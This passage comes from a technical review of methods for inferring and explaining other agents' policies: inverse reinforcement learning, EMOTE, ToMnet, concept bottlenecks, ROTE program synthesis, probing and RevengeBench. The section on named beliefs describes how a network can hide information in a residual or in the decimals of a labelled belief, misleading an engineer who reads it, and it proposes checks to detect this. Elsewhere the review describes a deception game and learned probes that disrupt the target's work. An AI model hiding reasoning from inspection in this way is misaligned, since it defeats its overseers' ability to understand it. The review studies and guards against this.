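A different feature ranks highest in each of the three sets of learned weights, yet all three produced nearly the same behaviour as the true weights. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between action probabilities was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.32 for an explorer with the opposite rewards. Some of the variation in the weights may come from having only 16 runs, but an engineer who read them as the explorer's priorities could have been badly misled, even while predicting its behaviour well.

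The medic's behaviour was harder to recover. With the learned weights, it evacuated nearly as many victims as the original medic, but its action probabilities differed from the original's by 0.10 to 0.13, about half the difference for a medic with the opposite rewards (0.25). When Wu and colleagues set the algorithm to assume that each agent expected its partner to have opposite goals, the weights did not converge. They conclude that the choice of starting profiles is crucial, which is a problem when modelling an unfamiliar agent.

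### Explaining another agent by analogy

EMOTE deals with the ambiguity by assuming that the other agent values things in much the same way as the observer, though the things they value may differ. Senadeera and colleagues compare the observer to someone who dislikes liquorice but can understand a friend's enjoyment of it by imagining chocolate.

The observer first learns its own value function $Q_{\text{obs}}$ from its own rewards. A second neural network, the imagination network, then turns each state *s* that the other agent faces into an imagined state $s_e$. Its training penalty has two parts:

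$$L = (1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(a,\, \pi_{\text{obs}}(\cdot \mid s_e)\big) + \delta\,\lVert s - s_e \rVert_1$$

$\pi_{\text{obs}}$ turns the observer's values into action probabilities, and CE is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the other agent's actual action *a*. The first part is therefore small if the observer, placed in the imagined state, would do what the other agent did. The second is small if the imagined state differs little from the real one, and $\delta$ sets the balance. The observer then reads off the other agent's values and infers its reward:

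$$\hat Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{obs}}(s_e,a), \qquad \hat R(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

The imagined state also serves as the explanation. Suppose A drives on when it has a load and yields when it doesn't. If B has no load and a low battery, the network might produce a state in which the robot has a load. An engineer could take this to mean that a low battery affects B's behavior the way a load affects A's.

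In the experiments, agents collected coloured pellets in small grid worlds. The imagination network usually turned the other agent's pellets into the observer's colour and the observer's pellets into plain floor. In two games, a button determined which agent could harm the other. The network tended to reverse the button's status, which is correct because the button gives the two agents opposite powers.

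Senadeera and colleagues then rewarded the observer partly for the other agents' inferred rewards. In a game with three agents, an observer using EMOTE took on average 1.75 to 1.88 of one neighbour's pellets, compared with 2.38 for a selfish observer. Observers using two older methods took 1.87 and 1.90, so EMOTE was not clearly better. In another game, the observer could open a door to a pellet that the other agent wanted. It did so in about 40% of episodes with EMOTE, 17% with an older method and 9% when selfish.

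In the imagined states from the door game, the network sometimes marked an object near the other agent's goal instead of the goal itself. The other agent was heading for the door, but the network turned the button in front of the door into one of the observer's pellets. That button opened the door, though the other agent couldn't use it. A decision tree can make a similar error by using the amber light instead of the battery. The network's error may even have helped the observer, which opened the door only 19% of the time with a hand-written translation that ignored the button.

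Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when the other agent's goals have no counterpart in the observer's. If the other agent has more varied goals than the observer, the model will be crude. If one agent collects objects and the other explores, there may be no good translation. Suppose A runs on mains power and has never needed a charger. The imagination network can still find some state in which A would drive on, so its predictions may be right while its explanation is wrong. A high fidelity score would not reveal this, because the first part of the penalty checks only actions.

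The claim that EMOTE infers a unique reward needs the same caution. It gets a single answer by using the observer's scale of values, and B's behaviour doesn't show that B shares that scale.

### Learning to read agents from many examples

All these methods depend on a hand-written assumption, such as rational planning or similar values. In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of many different agents. The aim was for it to learn what agents tend to do and how to identify what is distinctive about a new one.

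ToMnet has three parts:

- The character network reads records of an agent's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum is a summary of what this agent is like.
- The mental-state network reads the current episode so far and summarises what the agent may be up to now.
- The prediction network takes both summaries and the current state. It predicts the agent's next action, which objects the agent will pick up, and where it will spend its time.

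Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three parts together. The network's weights store what the agents have in common, while the summaries store what is specific to each agent. ToMnet therefore needs only a few episodes to model a new agent that resembles the training agents. ToMnets trained on one kind of agent made worse predictions about other kinds.

The agents moved around 11-by-11 grids with random walls and four coloured objects. Some acted at random, and ToMnet's predictions of them came close to those of exact Bayesian inference. Others planned optimal routes to a favourite object. When one of these made a long detour for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek out the same object in a new grid. When the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet leaned towards predicting that it would do so again.

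A harder test used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. One kind was blind but had a memory, one saw the squares around it but had no memory, and one had both. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and predicted 120 others, although the test agents came from only 30 separately trained networks, each used four times with the object colours swapped. This table gives the average loss for the next action on the test agents, where lower is better, and the equivalent probability that ToMnet gave to the agent's actual move:

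| Summaries available | Loss | Probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 33% |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 38% |
| Character only | 0.86 | 42% |
| Both | 0.73 | 48% |

Guessing at random among the five actions would be right 20% of the time. ToMnet's predictions rely on the character summary it is given. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave it the summary of a different agent, its loss rose to 1.69, which was worse than with no summary.

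ToMnet was also tested on a version of the Sally-Anne task. An agent saw its favourite object, walked away to reach a required square, and then turned back. While it was away, the objects sometimes swapped places. ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, but the agent saw only two squares in each direction. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would head back to the old location. However, ToMnet learned the limit on the agent's sight only approximately, and its predictions slightly overstated how much distant swaps affected agents.

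ToMnet made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues took this as a sign that an understanding of false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents. But Povinelli and Vonk's objection to the chimpanzee experiments also applies here. ToMnet may have learned only a pattern in behaviour, that agents rarely react to distant things, which would produce the same predictions.

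In another version, ToMnet also predicted the agents' beliefs. The agents had learned to report where they thought each object was, and ToMnet trained on those reports. A stranger's robot is unlikely to supply such reports. The reports also had no influence on what the agents did, so predicting them correctly doesn't explain the agents' actions.

The character summary was hard to read at first. With eight numbers per agent, no structure was visible, and with two, ToMnet trained poorly. Rabinowitz and colleagues solved this with an information bottleneck. They replaced each summary *e* with a probability distribution *q*, and charged the network for every departure from a fixed standard distribution *p*:

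$$\text{penalty} = c \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q(e \mid \text{past episodes}) \,\big\|\, p(e)\big)$$

Training now included a penalty, *c*, for storing information about an agent, and this penalty rose slowly. The network stopped using four of the eight numbers. Two of the others separated the three kinds of agent, and the remaining two separated agents by favourite object. The researchers also discovered from the plots that the agents without memory fell into two groups, which followed walls in opposite directions.

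Plots of the summaries let an engineer see which agents are alike and find unexpected groups. But the numbers in the summaries have no labels, and Rabinowitz and colleagues interpreted the plots by colouring each point according to facts they already knew. The mental-state summary has 3,872 numbers, and the prediction network that turns the summaries into actions is as opaque as the agents it models.

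### Giving the variables names in advance

A designer can choose a model's variables beforehand instead of interpreting them afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates quantities that people have named and then computes its output from those estimates. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to agents' beliefs. For example, an agent estimates whether a door is locked, and training compares this estimate with the truth. Because a few named beliefs may not be enough to act well, the network also passes on a residual, a compressed summary of everything else it observes.

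This method builds a readable agent rather than fitting a surrogate to an existing one. An engineer could use it for the warehouse's own robots, but applying it to someone else's robot would require knowing what that robot believed, including its false beliefs.

Oguntola and colleagues also had each agent predict the other agents' beliefs, and called these predictions second-order beliefs. If B's sensor fails, A's own belief should be that A is at the crossing, and its second-order belief should be that B thinks the crossing is clear. They added the accuracy of these predictions to the reward:

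$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell\big(\hat b^{(i)}, b^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $b^{(i)}$ is the belief of agent *i*, $\hat b^{(i)}$ is a prediction of that belief, *K* is the number of agents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of prediction in the reward. So an agent can increase its reward by moving to where it can observe others, as well as by predicting better from where it is. The agents need access to each other's beliefs during training but not afterwards.

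The test was a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which was the target. A team of agents could work out which one it was and had to stay close to it without giving it away to an adversary:

| Who received the second-order reward | Team's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and no named beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Nobody, but all had named beliefs | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
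| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the extra reward did better. With the reward, team members sometimes swapped landmarks, which could confuse an adversary that had to infer the target from their movements. Oguntola and colleagues stress that these are preliminary results from one simple game with five training runs per setting.

### What a named variable may hide

Labeling a variable "door locked" doesn't guarantee that the network uses it that way. The residual might also contain the state of the door, and the network could compute its actions from the residual instead of the named belief. An engineer who read the belief would then learn nothing about why the agent acted.

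Oguntola and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Their remedy is to penalise the mutual information between the named beliefs *b* and the residual *z*:

$$I(b;z) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(b,z)\,\big\|\,P(b)\,P(z)\big)$$

This is zero only if you can learn nothing about one from the other. They can't compute it exactly, so they train another network to estimate it, and the safeguard depends on how accurate that estimate is. They report how well the agents played, but not how much information about the beliefs remained in the residual. Full independence may also be unrealistic. If B's battery tends to be low late in the shift, the residual can't include the time without also containing some information about the battery.

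Information can also leak through the named variable. Suppose B's network estimates the probability that A is near as 0.97 when B is loaded and 0.93 when it isn't. The part of the network that chooses the action could then read B's load from the second decimal place, while an engineer would see only that A is probably near. Oguntola and colleagues reduce this risk by training the belief estimates only to match the truth, so that the task reward can't push extra information into them. But these estimates can still vary with B's load by accident, and the rest of the network can learn to use the difference.

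An engineer can check for both kinds of leak. One check is to swap in a belief from a different situation, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with ToMnet's character summaries, and see whether the action changes as the belief's name implies. If B still brakes after the engineer sets "A is near" to false, the network must be getting A's position from somewhere else. Another check is to round every belief to 0 or 1. If B then drives noticeably worse, either it was legitimately using its uncertainty or the decimals encoded information beyond what the belief's name describes.

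## Writing the other agent's policy as a program

Suppose robot B takes turns. When A is near and B is unloaded, B goes if it yielded last time and yields if it went. Two of these encounters can have the same distance, load and battery level, and B will still act differently. A tree that sees only the current state has to predict the same action in both, so it is right half the time. A short program can be right every time, because it can store a fact from one encounter to the next:

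```python
class RobotB:
    goes = False

    def act(self, near, loaded):
        if loaded or not near:
            return "go"
        self.goes = not self.goes
        return "go" if self.goes else "yield"
```

The variable `goes` flips whenever the robots meet with A near and B unloaded.

### Opponents as finite automata

Before language models could write code, researchers represented routines like this as finite automata. An automaton has a fixed set of internal states. Its current internal state $m_t$ determines its action, and the action and the next observation $o_{t+1}$ then determine its next internal state:

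$$a_t = \pi(m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = u(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Turn-taking needs three internal states. B yields in one and goes in the other two, which differ in what B will do the next time A is near and B is unloaded.

In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) assumed that an opponent in a repeated game is an automaton of this kind. They described how to find the best strategy against a known automaton and gave an algorithm that infers the automaton from a record of play. Two years later, in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, they replaced the single model with a probability distribution over several models to represent uncertainty about the opponent.

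*Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, by Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, analyses how hard it is to learn such an opponent. One difficulty is that part of an automaton's behaviour may appear only after a particular sequence of moves. Suppose B changes its behaviour only after A makes one particular series of ten go-or-yield choices. There are 1,024 possible series, and until A happens on the right one, B looks exactly like a robot that never changes.

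Automata can also be unwieldy. One of the test agents that Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) used in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* walks down to a wall, then right to another wall, and then back to where it started. A tree would need the agent's whole route as a feature to predict where it will stop. An automaton can remember the starting point, but on a 10-by-10 grid it needs at least 100 internal states to do so, one for each possible start, while a program needs only two variables.

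### How ROTE writes and weighs programs

Jha and colleagues' method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), starts from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. An observer can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Inverse planning would infer a goal and then compute a plan for it, whereas ROTE looks for a program that produces the actions directly:

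1. A language model reads the record of observations and actions and writes a Python program that could have produced it. It does this 30 times. The prompt asks for short, fast programs that have internal states and don't act at random.
2. ROTE runs each program on the recorded observations. At each step, the action that the program predicts gets probability $1-e$, and the other actions share $e$ equally.
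3. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with a prior that tends to favour short programs.
4. ROTE discards programs that crash or predict very badly, and the language model writes replacements.
5. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs on the current observation and takes a vote, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

If $\lambda$ is a program and $h$ is the record of *T* steps, the weights and the prediction are

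$$P(\lambda \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\lambda)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda), \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_\lambda P(\lambda \mid h)\, P(a \mid o, \lambda)$$

The prior $P(\lambda)$ is the product of the probabilities that the language model assigned to the program's tokens (words or pieces of words) as it generated them. Every extra token multiplies the prior by a number below one, so longer programs usually get less weight. However, these probabilities already depend on the record, so the same evidence affects both the prior and the likelihood. This can make ROTE overconfident.

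The replacement step is lenient, because it keeps any program that predicts at least one of 20 actions correctly. With six possible actions, random guessing would fail that test only 2.6% of the time.

### An update at the crossing

Suppose the language model has written three programs for B and A sets $e$ to 0.1. A then sees B yield when near and unloaded, go when near and loaded, and go when far and unloaded, where "near" and "far" refer to A's distance:

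| Program | Prior | Near, unloaded: yields | Near, loaded: goes | Far, unloaded: goes | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.19 |
| Yield if A is near | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0243 | 0.12 |
| Yield if A is near and B is unloaded | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1458 | 0.69 |

Each program's posterior probability is its product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.2106. After the first encounter alone, "yield if A is near" has the highest posterior probability, 0.54. The third encounter does not change the posterior because all three programs predict it equally well.

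When A is next near an unloaded B, the first program gives yielding a 10% chance and the other two give it 90%. The predicted chance that B yields is therefore 0.19 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.75. ROTE would predict that B yields, but A should still brake if a collision is more than three times as bad as a needless stop.

The choice of $e$ matters more as the log grows. Over the full 100 encounters, the program that ignores the battery makes three mistakes and the program that includes it makes none. With $e$ at 0.1, each mistake divides a program's likelihood by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the data favour the battery program by 9³ = 729 to 1. If the battery condition takes ten more tokens, each given a probability of one half by the language model, the prior favours the shorter program by 1,024 to 1. This outweighs the data, so ROTE treats the three dashes as noise. With $e$ at 0.01, the data would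 favour the battery program by about 970,000 to 1.

A single value of $e$ also can't represent a target that is more predictable in some states than others. B went in all 50 encounters where A was far, but with $e$ at 0.1 the vote can't give "go" more than a 90% chance.

Jha and colleagues justify preferring short programs with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives shorter programs a higher prior and bounds the total prediction error in terms of the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A simpler guarantee holds for any weighted vote that keeps all its programs and whose priors are fixed before the record is seen. The vote gives the record at least $P(\lambda)$ times the probability that program $\lambda$ gives it, so its total log-likelihood is at most $\log(1/P(\lambda))$ below that program's. For the third program in the table, this limit is 1.6, regardless of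 how many encounters are in the record. But the guarantee covers only programs on the list, and the 30 that the language model writes may not include a good one.

### How well ROTE predicts

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on three kinds of target. Ten agents followed hand-written scripts in a small grid world with walls and coloured blocks. Some scripts were simple patrols, and others used a search algorithm to find the shortest path to a block. Ten people then acted out the same ten scripts without seeing the code. Finally, robots controlled by language models did chores in Partnr, a household simulator, and ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools a robot would use next.

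Two of the rival methods also used language models. One simply asked the language model for the next action. The other, AutoToM, had it propose goals and beliefs and then applied inverse planning. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the best version of each method. In the grid world these are predictions of several steps ahead, and in the household they are for a single step:

| Method | Scripted agents | People | Household robots |
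|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Asking directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Guessing at random | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE was clearly the best of these. It also beat a behaviour-cloning network trained on 900 other trajectories of the same scripted agents, even though ROTE saw only the first 20 steps of the trajectory it had to continue. However, its predictions about people were wrong two times out of three.

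AutoToM's results are little better than chance and are weak evidence about inverse planning in general. With two of the three language models, it scored exactly zero on every kind of target, which suggests that it failed to produce usable answers.

None of the baselines was a trivial rule such as "the agent does what it did last time", which would do well on the back-and-forth patrols. Jha and colleagues instead checked whether ROTE was more accurate on agents that repeated themselves. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with repeated actions and 0.30 with revisited states, both of which they describe as extremely low. The 0.06 is reassuring, but a correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy, so ROTE may well benefit when agents retrace their steps. Scoring the trivial rule on the same trajectories would have been a more direct test.

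The household result is narrower than it looks because ROTE had to predict, for example, that a robot would pick something up, but not what it would pick up. Jha and colleagues also tested only one step in each episode, the last before the robot finished, which may not be typical of the other steps.

In another test, ROTE watched a scripted agent for 20 steps on one map and predicted its next ten actions on a different map, using the same programs and weights. Its accuracy fell but remained well above that of the other methods. Rules such as "follow the wall clockwise" have this advantage because they work wherever the walls are. But the agent followed the same script on both maps, so the test doesn't cover an agent that changes its routine because its reasons have changed, as B might if somebody moved its charger.

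ROTE's first prediction is slow because the language model writes all the programs then. After that, ROTE only has to run them. Over 30 predictions, it took far less total time than the methods that query a language model at every step. Robot A could therefore generate the programs between encounters and run them as it approaches the crossing.

### Comparing ROTE with people

Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to watch 20 steps and predict the next five. They report that ROTE reached human-level accuracy. For the scripted agents, they base this on a t-test that found no significant difference between ROTE and people (p = 0.31 for one step and p = 0.17 for several).

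A test that finds no difference doesn't show that two things are equal, because it may have been too weak to detect one. Suppose individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of 25 people would then have a standard error of 4 points, and the test would miss a true gap of 8 points about half the time. To show equality, Jha and colleagues would have had to choose the largest gap they considered negligible and show that the data rule out anything larger.

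The set-up favoured the people, who saw three extra trajectories of the same agent and had to predict five steps instead of ten. If their average accuracy was about the same as ROTE's, ROTE matched them with less information while predicting further ahead.

But the averages combine tasks with very different results. When the targets were human players, ROTE predicted mechanical routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, better than people did. People were much better at predicting players who patrolled the grid clockwise or moved all the pink blocks to a corner. An agent that relied on ROTE would therefore make different mistakes than a person would, and more of them when the target is pursuing a goal.

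### How much structure to impose

In most experiments, the prompt told the language model only that the target was an automaton. Jha and colleagues also tried defining the internal states explicitly (moderate structure), and having the language model describe a complete automaton in words before turning it into code (severe structure). In a separate variant, the language model first summarised the observations in plain English. With the same language model throughout, the accuracy was:

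| Version | Scripted agents | People | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light structure | 48% | 30% | 54% |
| Moderate structure | 44% | 31% | 47% |
| Severe structure | 46% | 30% | 44% |
| Summary first | 52% | 33% | 16% |

For people, the three levels of structure differ by less than their standard errors of about two points, so these figures don't support Jha and colleagues' conclusion that moderate structure is best. They reason that people's behaviour varies more than a strict automaton allows. With another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, light structure did best on people. The drop for household robots is more convincing, but Llama-3.1-8B showed no such drop and did best with severe structure.

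The clearest result is that the summary hurt performance in the household. The observations there were already detailed descriptions in words, and the summary probably left out details that the programs needed.

ROTE was about equally accurate whether it used the best program alone, the best 10 or all 30, so an engineer could read one program instead of 30. However, accuracy measures only whether the most likely action was correct. At the crossing, A would predict "yield" either way, but using only the best program would raise the predicted chance of yielding from 75% to 90%. A would then stop only if a collision was more than nine times as bad as a needless stop, rather than more than three times as bad.

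A readable program can also be a poor description of the target. One example from Jha and colleagues has the agent pick up a block if it is standing on one and otherwise take a random step that avoids walls and other agents, but none of the ten scripts works like that. In another example, the language model's program for a household robot included an internal state for recharging its battery, which the robot could not do. The same guess would have been correct for B. The language model's general information about robots helps when the target is typical but misleads otherwise.

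### Programs fitted to the choices of people, animals and language models

Psychologists also want short rules that predict recorded choices, and have begun to use language models to find them. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly revises the best-scoring programs so far. They applied it to the choices of three species that were learning which options gave rewards. For each species, the resulting programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) makes this kind of search more like ROTE by using sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that ROTE's replacement step comes from.

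Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used a successor to FunSearch to compare how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, all with patterns a player could exploit. The 411 people each played 300 rounds against one bot, and the four language models each played 20 such games against every bot. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner.

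The search scored each program on how well it predicted held-out choices and on how simple its code was. The best programs predicted the choices of people and of GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, about as well as a recurrent neural network did, and they predicted the other three models' choices better than the network did. Many programs of very different complexity fitted almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues studied the simplest program whose likelihood per move was within 0.005 of the best.

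Each of these programs includes a model of the opponent. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move, which takes three numbers. The Gemini programs count how often each move follows each of the three moves, which takes nine numbers, and the GPT 5.1 program uses 27. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger language models won more often because they kept a more detailed model of the opponent.

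That may be right, but the programs allow another explanation. Apart from the one for GPT OSS 120B, they also contain a table of how well each move has scored after each combination of the two players' previous moves. A player can use such a table to beat a bot that reacts to the last round, without having to predict the bot's move. The human program has this table too, so it might represent people who noticed how such a bot reacts as having learned which moves score well, rather than as having modelled the opponent. It is also a single program for 411 people, and an average over people with different strategies may look simpler than any one of those strategies.

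### Whether a good program describes the mechanism

A program can fit the data well for reasons that have nothing to do with the target. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, searched for programs that predict people's choices in planning, learning and memory tasks. They scored them by the Bayesian information criterion:

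$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $n$ is the number of choices and $L$ is the likelihood of those choices, and lower scores are better. The DisCo system rejects any program that acts at random, uses later data or uses the choice it is supposed to predict. It also removes parameters that duplicate each other or hardly vary between people.

When Kwon and colleagues switched off both safeguards in one version of the planning task, the average score improved from 221 to 158 but varied greatly between runs. About 18% of the accepted programs acted at random, and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. When the search started from a more complete model of planning, switching off both safeguards made little difference to the score. An older method, GeCCo, ended with an invalid program in two of five runs on each of the three tasks. The random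 walker that Jha and colleagues print would also fail DisCo's test.

Two valid programs can attribute the same behaviour to different causes. In the learning task, people chose among three options, and the best one changed every 15 rounds. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. The best program DisCo found has a single learning rate and lets the value of unchosen options fade, so it attributes these differences to how fast people forget. It fitted somewhat better, scoring about 70 against the standard model's 76 (lower is better). A more informative test would check whether people are slower to return to an option the longer they have left it unchosen, as they should be if they forget its value.

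Passing such a test is better evidence about the mechanism than a good fit, because nobody selected the program for passing it. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a search for short programs. The search also led to new predictions, some of which held when the researchers reanalysed existing data. Kwon and colleagues looked for links to measurements that the search had not used. One parameter in the planning task represents how much a person plans ahead. In the valid programs they report, this parameter was lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQs, as earlier research had found. The correlations were weak, at most 0.23 in size, but they recurred from run to run. Without the check for invalid programs, some runs fitted the data better but no longer showed this pattern.

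Wang and colleagues offer their programs as hypotheses and do not claim that language models work this way inside. They suggest looking for the opponent model in the network's internal activity, which is possible when the language model's weights are available.

Jha and colleagues argue that if a belief is just a disposition to act, then inferring a program's internal states amounts to inferring the agent's beliefs. But programs with different internal states can produce the same actions. For example, one program for B might contain the rule "if the battery is low, go", and another might model a distance sensor that fails when the battery is low. ROTE would give more weight to the first because it is shorter. To test which fits B better, an engineer with access to B could feed it a correct distance reading while A is near, B is unloaded and the battery is low. If B yields, the longer program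 is the better description.

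## Testing a model by probing the other agent

An engineer who can feed robot B a corrected distance reading can test directly what B responds to. Robot A can't do this, but it can choose how it approaches the crossing, which partly determines the situations B faces.

### Different rules that fit the same log

Suppose A's log lacked the ten encounters in which B's battery was low. In the other 90, B yields whenever A is near and B is unloaded, and goes otherwise. A rule that ignores the battery matches all 90 encounters, and so does a rule that B always goes when its battery is low. Distance, load and battery level produce eight situations, and the shortened log covers four of them. B could yield or go in each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules have perfect fidelity on this log. More encounters with a charged battery would not rule out any of them.

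A policy is identifiable from a set of data if no other candidate fits the data equally well. The two rules above differ only when A is near, B is unloaded and the battery is low. If B always follows its rule, seeing B in that situation once is enough to tell which of the two is wrong.

Targets with memory are harder to identify. In the 1950s, Moore proved that whatever experiments are performed on a finite automaton, some other automaton would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. For example, the other automaton might count its inputs and change its behaviour after the last test. Experiments can therefore identify a policy only among the candidates the modeller considers, such as programs below a certain length. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains that Moore also found an automaton whose starting state no single experiment can determine, even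 though for each pair of its states, some experiment can tell the two apart. One test may change the internal state and so destroy the evidence that another test needs. An engineer can restart a program to run both tests from the same state, but A can't return B to an earlier state.

### Choosing a probe

A good probe creates a situation in which the plausible models disagree. If $P(\lambda)$ is the probability of model $\lambda$ and $H$ is the entropy of a prediction in bits, the expected information from situation *x* is

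$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H\Big(\sum_\lambda P(\lambda)\,P(a \mid x,\lambda)\Big) - \sum_\lambda P(\lambda)\,H\big(P(a \mid x,\lambda)\big)$$

Suppose A considers the two rules equally likely and expects B to depart from its rule 10% of the time. An encounter with A near, B unloaded and a low battery then gives A an expected 0.53 bits of information about which rule B follows, and every other encounter gives none. Seeing B go once in this situation raises the probability of the battery rule from 50% to 90%, and seeing B go twice raises the probability to 99%.

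DAgger can query the target's action in any state, but A has to wait for B's battery to run down. The amber light shows when the battery is low, so A can time its approach. In the full log, A was far away in seven of the ten low-battery encounters, so it learned nothing about the disputed case from those seven.

Being careful can stop A from learning. If A brakes whenever the amber light is on, B finds the crossing clear and goes, whichever rule it follows. A's prediction that B will go is right every time, and A never discovers whether B would have yielded. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the players predict each other's actual moves correctly but may be wrong about what would happen if they played differently.

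A probe is more worthwhile the more often A will use the answer. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to yield or dash on a low battery, and brakes to be safe. This situation comes up three times in 100 encounters. If a slow approach that reveals B's rule reduces A's reward as much as two needless stops, and has a 50% chance of showing that braking is unnecessary, A recovers the loss after about 133 encounters on average. Carmel and Markovitch's 1998 method applies this principle by valuing every action by its long-run contribution to the agent's reward. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) had found that exploring the opponent's behaviour could significantly improve a model-based agent's results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

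A should also commit to a prediction before each probe. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) makes this point about models of an environment. Predicting the result of a chosen intervention is a stricter test than fitting recorded data, because it rules out fitting an explanation to the result afterwards.

### An agent that learns to probe

Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a neural network to find useful probes. In one task, the target agent walks to the other half of a room through the closest gap in a wall. If there is only one gap and it never moves, an observer can't tell whether the target looks for the shortest path or repeats a fixed route. When the network removed a block from the wall, the target took the new gap.

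The learner summarises the target's behaviour so far in a short list of numbers, $m^t$, which it uses to predict the next action. Its reward for probing is the change in that summary:

$$r^t = \lVert m^t - m^{t-1} \rVert^2$$

This doesn't require a list of candidate rules, but it rewards any change in the target's behaviour, including changes the learner could already predict.

During training, the learner saw essentially one layout per task. Shu and colleagues then gave it new layouts and had it do the target's job using its model of the target. It succeeded this often:

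| Training | Finding the gap | Maze with locked doors | Joining coloured blocks | Sorting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned probes | 71% | 36% | 43% | 82% |
| Random interference | 13% | 0% | 23% | 80% |
| Watching only | 11% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

In the sorting task, where the learner could alter the numbers, random interference worked almost as well as learned probes. Variety was apparently enough there, but in the other tasks it mattered which changes the learner made. The observer that only watched saw very little variety, so its results don't show how well it would have done after watching the target in many layouts.

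The learned probes also interfered with the target. The learner earned a reward each time the target changed its plan, so in the maze it learned to place doors that sent the target back and forth for tools. As a result, the target finished within the time limit less often. A warehouse robot that probed like this would delay deliveries.

### RevengeBench

In RevengeBench, a language model writes programs that serve as the probes. Rahmani and colleagues took their hidden targets from CodeClash, a competition in which language models write programs that play games. They started with nearly 15,000 submissions, removed broken and near-duplicate ones, and selected 40 for each of five games. They used the 15 strongest from each game as targets, for a total of 75. Weaker programs often make poor targets because their rules are trivial, such as always folding in poker.

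A language model, the learner, has five rounds to reconstruct each target:

1. The target plays 20 games against other programs. The learner receives the records and a list of states in which its current code would have acted differently.
2. The learner has 30 steps in which to read files, run analyses and edit its code.
3. During those steps, it may write up to five probes. Each is an opponent that plays against the target, and the learner can use the record of that game in its next edit.

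The score is the graded distance between the code's actions and the target's in held-out games.

In one BattleSnake game, GPT-5 wrote a probe that always chose among safe moves in the same order, so that the target's preferences would be easier to see. It then checked whether the target was moving towards food, and found a state in which the target moved up although a food-chasing rule suggested left. To find out how the target breaks ties, GPT-5 looked at a state in which a vertical and a horizontal move would both bring the target closer to food. It concluded that the target rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves in a tie.

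The twelve models closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the initial distance. The strongest models matched up to 7 of the 75 targets almost perfectly. Poker was the easiest game, and scores varied most in RobotRumble, from 5% to 72%. Stronger players were no harder to reconstruct than weaker ones.

### How much the probes helped

Rahmani and colleagues ran four of the models with and without probes, and also tried two other methods. These are the average distances over the five games, where lower is better:

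| Model | With probes | Watching only | Text summaries | Best of five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 (without poker) | No valid code |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.34 (without poker) | No valid code |

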